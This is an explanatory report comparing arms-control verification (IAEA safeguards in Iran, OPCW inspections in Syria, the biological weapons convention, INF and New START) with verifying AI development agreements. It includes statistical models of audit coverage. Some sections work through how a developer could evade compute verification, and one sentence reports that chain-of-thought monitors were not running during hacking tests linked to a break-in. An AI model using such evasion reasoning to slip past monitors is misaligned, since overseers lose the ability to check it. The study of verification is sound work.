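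Each year, the IAEA draws one of two favourable conclusions about a state. The narrower one is that the state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The other, called the broader conclusion, is that all of its nuclear material did. To draw the broader conclusion, the IAEA needs the access that an Additional Protocol gives, and it must have found no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

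Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards during 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had a protocol in force. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 and only the narrower one for 61. In June 2026, the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported that 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation. Even after a state signs a protocol, the IAEA has to evaluate the whole state before drawing the broader conclusion, and this often takes years.

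The 45 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol in 2024 could get at most the narrower conclusion, and some may not get even that. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, the original version of which suspends their duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. The IAEA writes that this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion about them. The exemption is reasonable if a state has very little material, but the IAEA can't check whether that is true.

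### Iran and the loss of continuity of knowledge

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and what has happened to it. Inspectors who have measured a container can still rely on that measurement months later if the seal is intact. If they lose sight of the container for too long, they know only what it once held. Confidence in the inventory then declines, as Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* (2026) explains.

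Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, its most sensitive material, and that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, or 98%. The rest of the estimate came from operating records. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60%. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure of 25 kg per bomb.

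Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting and withdrew its staff for their safety. In July, Iran suspended cooperation by law. An agreement reached in Cairo in September allowed some visits, and by November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the IAEA (2025). They had not visited any of the attacked facilities. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, and new attacks in February 2026 ended inspections again.

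Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in June 2026, but the UK government (2026) told the IAEA's board that they had no access to any facility in the following reporting period. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The same month, the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance.

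Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025) reports that IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. By the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, Iran's stock had gone 17 months without a check. Inspectors also couldn't account for 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

As a result, the IAEA has drawn neither conclusion about Iran. It says it can give no credible assurance about undeclared material until Iran applies the Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped doing in February 2021. In the November report, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it also could not rule out that declared material had been diverted. The IAEA lacks the evidence to say whether any was.

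Future access would repair only part of the damage. If inspectors returned and found only 400 kg of the 440.9 kg of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, the missing 40.9 kg would contain up to 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. It might be under rubble, or someone might have moved it before or after the bombing. Even if inspectors found all 440.9 kg, they would have to account for the less enriched stock to be confident that Iran had not produced more of the highly enriched uranium.

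Inspectors searching for hidden enrichment plants need to know how many centrifuges Iran has. Since February 2021, the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make and test them. Iran could have built centrifuges for an undeclared site in that time, so the gap in production records makes hidden plants harder to find.

In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to examine when the first attacks began. The IAEA does not know the plant's precise location, which shows that a declaration can be true and still give a Verifier almost nothing to check.

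Iran argues that the attacks have made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action, and The Business Times notes that attacks on Iran twice followed IAEA findings. The United States has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but rejects the idea that a state can suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. A similar fear that inspections could help an enemy reportedly led Saddam Hussein to obstruct inspectors, and a state can have this fear even with nothing to hide.

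### How far AI chips resemble plutonium

One argument for comparing AI verification with nuclear safeguards is that both involve physical products that few facilities can make and that inspectors can count. Only a few plants in the world can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and few factories make advanced AI chips. Harack and colleagues find that AI agreements similar to past agreements on sensitive technologies, such as civilian nuclear energy, are roughly as verifiable. One example is an agreement to transfer chips to another state.

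They are less optimistic about rules for what chips compute, which they consider unverifiable today. Like chips, nuclear material has mostly lawful uses, but to make a bomb from declared plutonium, a state has to remove it from its declared location, which reduces the stock there. A developer can use its chips to train a forbidden model overnight and to serve customers again in the morning without moving them from their racks, so inspectors who count the chips will find them all.

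Compute accounting is the nearest equivalent to the nuclear balance, but it is much less precise. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, the declared work accounted for 42% of what the chips could have done at their published speed. The plutonium plant's balance had an uncertainty of 1%, and the plant could still have lost enough plutonium for several bombs without anyone noticing.

Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner with 8 kg less, but copying a model's weights causes no loss that an inventory could show. South Africa could melt down its nuclear weapons and present the uranium for measurement, but a developer that deletes a dangerous model in front of inspectors can't show that it deleted every copy.

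Nuclear work also leaves traces that are hard to remove. Grossi told the IAEA's board in 2025 that inspectors had found uranium particles at three sites Iran had never declared. The IAEA concluded that the sites had been part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Although Iran had tried to clean them, the particles were still there some fifteen years later. A finished computation leaves no such residue in a building. A power meter can detect training's pattern of power use only while the training is under way. Afterwards, a Verifier depends on saved records, which the developer may control.

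Continuity of knowledge therefore matters even more for AI. Inspectors who regained access to Iran and found all the uranium in place, at the same enrichment level, would have fairly good evidence of what had happened to it in their absence. But if they returned to a data centre after a year and found all the chips in place, they would still not know what the chips had computed. A device that recorded fingerprints of all the traffic during the gap could preserve some of the evidence, provided nobody had switched it off.

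Inspections are also harder to time for AI than for plutonium. Monthly checks on plutonium make sense because a state needs weeks to turn it into a weapon. On the figures used earlier, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in three days, so a monthly visit would usually come too late. The significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades, whereas an equivalent threshold for chips would soon be too high as training became more efficient.

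Early notice may be more useful to borrow. Under the IAEA's original rule, a state normally had to send the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under the current rule, it must do so as soon as it decides to build. Iran stopped following that rule in 2021 and has since announced reactors without sending early designs. A similar rule for AI would require companies to declare a data centre when they decide to build it, so inspectors could plan where to put taps and meters before the chips were running.

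Many critics reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Krawec cites Horowitz (2024) and lists the usual objections about differences in the technology, enforcement and the role of states. The enforcement objection has some merit, since the IAEA has been unable to compel even Iran, which is bound by a treaty. Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one and asks which could work for AI, with or without a central authority. She takes no side on whether to create such an agency.

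She considers a public database of news, company statements and chip shipments the most feasible of the three tools she discusses in detail, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission, though she accepts that it would be incomplete. She ranks voluntary reports by developers second. These would contain only what a developer chose to disclose. She considers confidential inventories of all the hardware in each data centre the least feasible, because they require an authority that can compel companies to submit them. Of the three tools, only these inventories could give inspectors a full count to check against the hardware in the building.

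Harack and colleagues think that about five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable. States would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results. Harack and colleagues point out that cryptography already protects communications across the internet, so digital checks need not be weaker than physical ones. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record since a device made it, but it can't supply a record for a computer that had no device attached. A Verifier would still need the kind of search that the IAEA took up after Iraq to find those computers.

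## What chemical, biological and missile treaties verify and leave out

The IAEA now tries to assess all nuclear activity in a country. Other weapons treaties verify less. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit a sample of declared chemical plants, and any member can demand a search elsewhere. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In two missile treaties, Washington and Moscow counted a few large objects and agreed to leave the rest unchecked.

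| Treaty | What states declare | What inspectors check | What the checks leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (since 1997) | Weapons, weapons plants, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts | Destruction of declared weapons, and a sample of civilian plants | Small plants and police stocks of tear gas |
| Biological Weapons Convention (since 1975) | Some laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, in reports that many states never send | Nothing | All facilities |
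| INF Treaty (1988–2019) | Ground-launched missiles with a range of 500–5,500 km, with their launchers and bases | Declared sites and one factory gate in each country, until 2001 | Warheads, and missiles on ships and aircraft |
| New START (2011–2026) | Long-range missiles, launchers, heavy bombers and deployed warheads | Declared bases, up to 18 times a year | Stored warheads and short-range nuclear weapons |

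### Routine inspections of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical held for use as a weapon. Inspectors can't observe intentions, so their routine work relies on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals, such as sarin, that have almost no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have large-scale industrial uses. States also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

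The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out chemical weapons inspections. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counted 193 member states in December 2025. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Its checks on civilian industry are much less extensive. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists plans for 200 industry inspections in 2025, 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. About 130 of the 200 were for plants making unlisted organic chemicals. There are roughly 4,000 such plants, so each can expect a visit about once in 30 years. Coverage of these plants is high, because inspectors could choose almost any of them, but the chance of catching a violation at a particular plant in a given year is low.

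Police tear gas falls outside routine inspection. States must declare which riot control agents they hold, but they don't have to let inspectors check their stocks, so the OPCW can't verify that states use the agents only for policing. Its scientific advisers reviewed 59 chemicals that states had declared as riot control agents and found that only 17 met the definition. Laboratories have since confirmed one of the 17, CS gas, in samples that Ukraine collected along the front line, where the convention forbids its use as a weapon.

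The schedules can also be out of date. Novichok nerve agents were not on them when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and members did not add them until 2019. The general ban already covered Novichoks, but plants had no routine duty to declare them. A compute threshold in an AI law can become outdated in the same way.

### Managed access

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would take their trade secrets, so the convention allows managed access, which lets a site hide things unrelated to weapons. During an inspection demanded by another state, staff may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off screens. They may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. They can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random to enter. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to show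 by other means that what it concealed has nothing to do with a violation.

The rule on samples resembles the confidential tests that Baker and colleagues propose for AI. Such tests are easier in chemistry because sarin, for example, has a known structure that an instrument can identify. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that make a model's weights dangerous.

Krawec thinks developers might be more willing to submit hardware inventories if a verification authority kept them private. This would keep the inventories from rivals and the public, whereas managed access also limits what inspectors see. Outside assessors at AI companies already work under limits on what they can see, but the terms OpenAI and Anthropic have announced do not clearly include the duty that comes with managed access, which is to offer other evidence in place of what is withheld. A developer with that duty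 could still refuse to show a model's architecture, but it would have to propose another way to answer the assessors' question.

### A search that no state has requested

The convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections, in which any member can demand that inspectors visit a named place in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It can then negotiate the site's boundary but must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival.

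The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW's staff can't start one on their own. A government that requested one would have to accuse another openly, might have to reveal how it got its information, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. States have preferred improvised missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine.

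The arrangements for these inspections have deteriorated through lack of use. By May 2025, 51 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 20 had provided inadequate or no information about visas. The OPCW still trains for the inspections, but it warns that such gaps could seriously delay a team.

Most of the AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also include challenge inspections. The chemical treaty's record suggests that an AI agreement should let inspectors start a search, or make searches so frequent that requesting one no longer seems like an accusation. The agreement should also shorten the delay between notice and access, which could be about five days under the chemical timetable. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in three days, leaving two to move the weights and erase the logs.

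### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, over time, 27 production facilities. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025) confirms that all 27 facilities and the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 were destroyed.

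The OPCW doubted that Syria had declared everything. In April 2014 it set up a team to establish whether the declaration was accurate and complete, and the team held 28 rounds of talks with the Syrian authorities. Syria had submitted 17 amendments by January 2022, according to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022), and 20 by January 2025. The amendments added another production facility, several research facilities, new chemical agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. The team raised 26 issues and resolved seven. Throughout, the OPCW refused to call the declaration accurate and complete.

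Repeated visits to a known site did not always resolve questions about it. At Barzah, a government research centre, a sample taken in November 2018 contained a Schedule 2 chemical. More than six years later, the OPCW still had no explanation for it.

Syria's new government let inspectors in after President Bashar al-Assad fell on 8 December 2024. By November 2025 they had visited 15 suspected sites and four declared ones. The OPCW's head reported that the old government had deliberately left important parts of its chemical weapons programme out of its declaration. In January 2026 Syria handed over 34 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents, according to OPCW (2026).

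In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Hammoud's *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (2026), written for the Syrian state news agency, reports that some were of the types used at Ghouta in 2013 and in two attacks in 2017. So in 2017, four years after joining the treaty, Syria was still using weapons that it had told inspectors it did not have. In June the new government declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and an ingredient of nerve agents.

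In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. They were unfilled, and 19 issues remained open (Defence24, *Assad’s chemical legacy*). In November a team found what it believes is more equipment from the programme (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The new government has an interest in blaming the old one, and Russia's delegate complained at the Security Council in June that the OPCW had assigned blame too quickly (UN News, *Syria*). But the OPCW's own inspectors found the munitions, and its doubts about the declaration began a decade before the change of government.

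Nobody can yet calculate what share of Syria's chemical weapons programme the first inspectors could reach. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. If all of those prove relevant, the declared sites were at most 21% of the total. If only the three facilities declared in June prove relevant, the original 26 were 90%. The OPCW could tell from contradictions in Syria's account that it was incomplete, but to find what was missing, it needed a government willing to give it access. Assessors at an AI company would face the same problem, because they would need the company's cooperation to find activity it had not disclosed.

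### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It created no inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Since 1987, members have also been expected to exchange annual reports on high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but many don't submit one, and nobody checks the reports that are submitted.

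The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme was run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

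From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add compliance checks to the treaty. States would have declared certain laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and could have investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and no later attempt has produced an inspection system.

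The United States took this position because it feared that inspections would create false confidence. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. A state can keep a small seed culture and grow what it needs in days or weeks, so there may be no stockpile to find, and staff can clean the equipment before inspectors arrive. Inspectors would therefore usually write the same report whether or not a plant was violating the treaty. If governments treated that report as proof of compliance, they might relax their intelligence work and their defences, and a violator could cite it as evidence of good conduct.

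Iraq's case gives some support for this. UN inspectors visited the Al Hakam plant in 1991 and were told that it made protein for animal feed. It had in fact made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons.

But the same inspectors later exposed the programme by checking quantities. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could use, and it couldn't account for some 17 tonnes. When the inspectors confronted it with the figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive programme, a month before the defection that revealed how far its weapons work had advanced. A single visit to a dual-use plant may prove very little, but a violator has to keep its imports, staffing and output consistent with one another for years.

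The false-confidence argument also assumes that governments will misread a weak result. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a plant is making weapons, and that an inspection would detect this one time in ten if it were true. After a clean inspection, the chance is still about 18%. A government that understands this loses only the cost of the visit and any secrets it exposed. The mistake is treating 18% as zero, and careful reporting can make that less likely. Having no inspectors didn't make the convention's members more realistic either, since the Soviet Union continued its programme for two decades after signing.

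Data centres resemble vaccine plants in this respect, and compute accounting is the closest equivalent to counting growth medium. The 17 tonnes of missing growth medium had to be explained because they must have gone somewhere. A gap in compute accounts is weaker evidence of hidden activity, since the chips may only have been idle.

### Missiles, factory gates and serial numbers

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and both sides could keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles they destroyed.

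A complete ban is easier to check than a limit. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, someone who sees one has to establish whether the total exceeds 100. Under the INF Treaty, once the deadline for destruction had passed, even one missile of a banned type was a violation, wherever it was found.

Inspectors first counted everything at the declared sites and watched the destruction. Each side could then carry out up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A quota limits disruption and spying, and the inspected side doesn't know in advance which sites the other will choose.

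The hardest case was a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. It had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside. Under an arrangement called portal monitoring, American inspectors lived beside the plant, checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and X-rayed the canisters to tell the two types apart. They had no general right to enter the workshops. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, in the same way.

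These arrangements covered the two parties' declared sites. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it held SS-23 missiles, which the treaty banned but its data had not listed. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before signing. On-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence, which it couldn't fully publish. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

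New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique alphanumeric code, which its owner reported to the other side. The two governments exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when items moved. Inspectors could then compare a missile's code with its reported location, so neither side could pass off an extra missile as one already counted.

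Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts covered the warheads before the inspectors counted them, to protect the design. Suppose 5 of the 50 missiles at every base carried more warheads than declared. One inspection would have a 10% chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten would have a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^10).

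The count was precise because it covered only deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile. Some 1,700 of these were deployed on long-range missiles and at bomber bases, and the treaty did not limit the rest. Both governments accepted this because a warhead in storage can't reach another continent in half an hour, and because inspecting storage bunkers would have revealed far more than counting missiles.

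Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would respect the treaty's limits. The US State Department later reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit during 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

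### How far a narrow object would work for AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) argues that a technology is easier to control by treaty when outsiders can readily tell military from civilian use and when it is not deeply embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more intrusive access. If the technology is also deeply embedded, that access exposes many unrelated secrets. Both factors make long-range missiles easier to control than biology. Computing for AI is closer to biology, since the same chips serve customers, train models and support intelligence agencies.

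This favours regulating an object that inspectors can recognise without knowing its purpose. A treaty could ban any unregistered cluster above a certain size. As with the INF missiles, finding one would be enough to prove a violation, whatever the cluster had been doing. Unique identifiers and portal monitoring suit this rule well, because each new chip has to leave its factory through a gate. A gateway on a data centre's network cables applies the same idea less effectively, because a model can be useful without leaving the building, while a missile is useless to its owner until it leaves the factory.

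A rule that covers only a narrow object leaves other activity unchecked. Inspectors enforcing a limit on large clusters would not learn whether a developer had tested a model before its staff began using it. Developers could also switch to distilling existing models or training on smaller clusters, much as the INF Treaty left both sides free to build cruise missiles for ships and aircraft. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the size limit as training became more efficient, which the missile treaties never required.

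Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper on the four subgoals, concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development could become no harder than problems nuclear arms control had managed. He recommended, among other preparations, building an incomplete system early, with legal powers that would let inspectors close its gaps quickly when governments wanted them to. The chemical convention shows the value of this, because when Syria's new government opened the country, an organisation was ready to go in with trained inspectors and questions that had gone unanswered for ten years.

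## How much confidence partial coverage can give

No Verifier can check everything, so governments must decide how much unchecked activity they can accept. The United States faced this decision in 1987, when critics of the INF Treaty feared that the Soviet Union would secretly keep some banned missiles. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, defended a standard called effective verification, which did not require certainty.

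### Detecting a significant violation in time

Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes Nitze's standard for verification, which required that if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States could detect it early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. A treaty can meet this standard even if small violations go unnoticed. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations.

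In a speech preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling this out, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access. But he argued that a useful hidden force would need flight tests, trained troops and bases, all of which the United States could detect. William Colby, a former CIA director, also told senators that the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force", according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

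Senator Jesse Helms was not reassured. He cited intelligence data suggesting that the Soviets had up to 300 medium-range missiles beyond the 650 they had declared (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). If so, the declaration could have covered as little as 68% of the total. Nitze's argument could still hold, because missiles that nobody could test would become steadily less reliable.

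None of the violations that the US government reported to Congress in 1993 involved a hidden force of this size. Hafemeister considers the six definite violations militarily insignificant. For example, some missiles had briefly been outside the boundary of a site where the Soviets were destroying them. The one probable violation involved 72 SS-23 missiles in Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and East Germany, which had revealed its missiles in 1990.

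How much confidence partial coverage can give depends largely on which violations count as significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations of earlier agreements had often been militarily significant, citing the development of the SS-25 missile. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, instead questions whether the United States has the political will to respond to violations promptly, and without that will, early detection achieves little.

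A government applying Nitze's standard to AI would have to decide how large a violation matters and how quickly it could respond. It could not rely on hidden models becoming useless, because a developer can test a model where it was trained and saved weights don't degrade. The model may fall behind newer ones, but if it can help someone build a weapon, it will keep that ability.

### Random and chosen placement

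Let c stand for coverage and p for sensitivity, the chance that the checks reveal a violation within their reach. Sensitivity depends on whether inspectors pick the right item and whether they recognise what is wrong with it. If a violation is equally likely to occur anywhere, it falls within coverage with probability c, so:

P(detection) = c × p

If both are 0.9, the Verifier has an 81% chance of detecting the violation. Accidents may come close to this case, because an engineer who misconfigures a test isn't trying to avoid the Verifier. But accidents can cluster where checks are weak. For example, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

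A developer that intends to cheat and knows what the checks can't reach will put the violation there, so the chance of detection will be close to zero whether coverage is 50% or 99%. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a Verifier who can't find hidden facilities monitors only the computing power that others choose to show.

Higher coverage can still make cheating harder if the uncovered part is too small, slow or expensive to use for a serious violation. A Verifier therefore needs to know what someone could do with the uncovered part, as well as the percentage covered.

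### How many items to check

Within coverage, inspectors can often achieve a high detection probability by checking only a sample. Suppose a developer declares N training jobs, of which d declarations are false, and inspectors check n jobs at random. Each false declaration has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors will accept a chance β of missing them all, they can solve for the sample size:

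n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA uses this approximation. If five of 100 jobs are falsely declared and inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all five, they should check 37 jobs. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that, in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards, an exact calculation gives the same sample size or up to three fewer items. In this example, it also gives 37.

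If all 37 sampled declarations are true, the inspectors have good evidence that fewer than five of the 100 are false, but not that all 100 are true. A single false declaration would have a 63% chance of escaping the sample, and inspectors would need to check 90 jobs to have a 90% chance of finding it. Similarly, according to guidance from NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, sampling can show that a pest infestation is below a certain level, but never that there is none.

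This gives a cheat a reason to concentrate the violation in as few items as possible, but a large falsification is easier to recognise. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains how the IAEA deals with this tradeoff. Someone who wants enough material for a bomb could empty a few containers, or take a little from each of many and hope that the shortfalls look like measurement error. Analysts calculate the detection probability for a range of such options and report the lowest.

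A thief can do better still by combining different kinds of material. Bevill and colleagues' example is an enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of uranium, using invented but realistic figures. The thief's best plan is to take about 20% of the required amount from the depleted uranium, with a 2.6% risk of detection, and 80% from the enriched uranium, with an 8.8% risk. The overall detection probability is:

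1 − (1 − 0.026) × (1 − 0.088) ≈ 0.112

The overall probability of detecting a theft cannot be higher than the probability for the least protected kind of material, because the thief could take everything from there. Similarly, a developer that splits its violation among the four subgoals of AI verification might face a lower risk of detection than if the whole violation fell under the weakest subgoal.

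These calculations also assume that every item of one kind contains the same amount of material, an assumption that *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines. This would be a poor assumption for AI training jobs, which differ enormously in size. Suppose one of the 100 jobs used half of all the computation. A random sample of 37 jobs would miss it 63% of the time. If inspectors instead picked five chip-hours at random and examined the jobs that used them, they would find the large job 97% of the time.

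### What a clean audit should change

Let π be the probability of a violation, in the Verifier's judgement, before an audit. If violations occur at random places, a violator passes the audit with probability 1 − cp. If there are no false alarms, a compliant developer always passes. The total chance of a clean result is therefore π(1 − cp) + (1 − π), or 1 − πcp. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a violation after a clean result is:

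π(1 − cp) / (1 − πcp)

If the probability of a violation starts at 20%, and coverage and sensitivity are both 0.9, it falls to about 4.5% when verification finds nothing. This result is much less reassuring if the developer may have deliberately placed the violation in activity that verification doesn't cover.

| Where a violator would act | Detection probability | Chance of a violation after a clean audit |
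|---|---|---|
| At a random place | 81% | 4.5% |
| Outside coverage half the time, otherwise at a random place | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Always outside coverage | 0% | 20% |

Repeating the audit improves the first result only slightly. Even if repeated checks eventually found every violation they could reach, they would still miss 10% of randomly placed violations, so the chance of a violation could not fall below 2.4%.

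The confidence a clean audit gives also depends on how likely a government thought a violation was beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier might accept 90% confidence. If a government starts with a 20% suspicion, a clean audit provides this when the detection probability is at least 56%. If it starts at 50%, the detection probability must be at least 89%. Two governments could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same audit is good enough.

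Confidence also shrinks when a conclusion depends on several claims. If a Verifier is 90% confident that each of the four subgoals holds, and the subgoals are independent, it should be only 66% confident that all four do.

The formula treats c and p as known, but a Verifier can only estimate them. Estimates of sensitivity often come from tests in which researchers try to cheat, so a real violator who uses a method nobody thought of may be much less likely to be caught. Coverage is even harder to estimate because the developer's total activity includes activity the Verifier doesn't know about.

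False alarms barely change the meaning of a clean result. If 5% of audits of compliant developers raised a false alarm, the 4.5% in the example would become 4.8%. False alarms matter much more when interpreting an alarm. If 20% of developers were violating the rule at random places, about 80% of alarms would be genuine. If only 1% were, 14% of alarms would be genuine, so a Verifier who punished every developer that set off an alarm would mostly punish innocent ones.

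Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. The Verifier could first ask for an explanation, then investigate or demand more intrusive checks in one area. Temporary shutdowns and partial penalties would come later.

### What someone could do with the last 2%

Suppose a Verifier accounts for 98% of the computation in a cluster of 200,000 AI chips. The remaining 2% is equivalent to 4,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the time needed for a training run of 10^25 FLOP is:

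10^25 / (4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 6.25 million seconds ≈ 72 days

A run of that size reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so 98% coverage of a single cluster could still allow a significant violation. By contrast, Nitze's argument might have held even if the Soviets had declared only 68% of their missiles.

To make the same run take a year, the Verifier would have to reduce the unexplained part to about 790 chips, or 0.4% of the cluster. The power-meter tests on single chips left far more than 0.4% unexplained.

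Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could also combine the unexplained remainders at several sites by splitting the run across them. Five such clusters, each with 2% unexplained, would together provide 20,000 chips and shorten the run to about 14 days.

The example assumes that the developer can set aside whole chips for the hidden run. If the 2% were idle seconds scattered across all 200,000 chips, it would be much harder to use for training, because the chips in a large run have to work in step. It might still be useful for inference, such as running agents that write code. The Verifier would therefore need to know how much capacity was unexplained, and when and where it was available.

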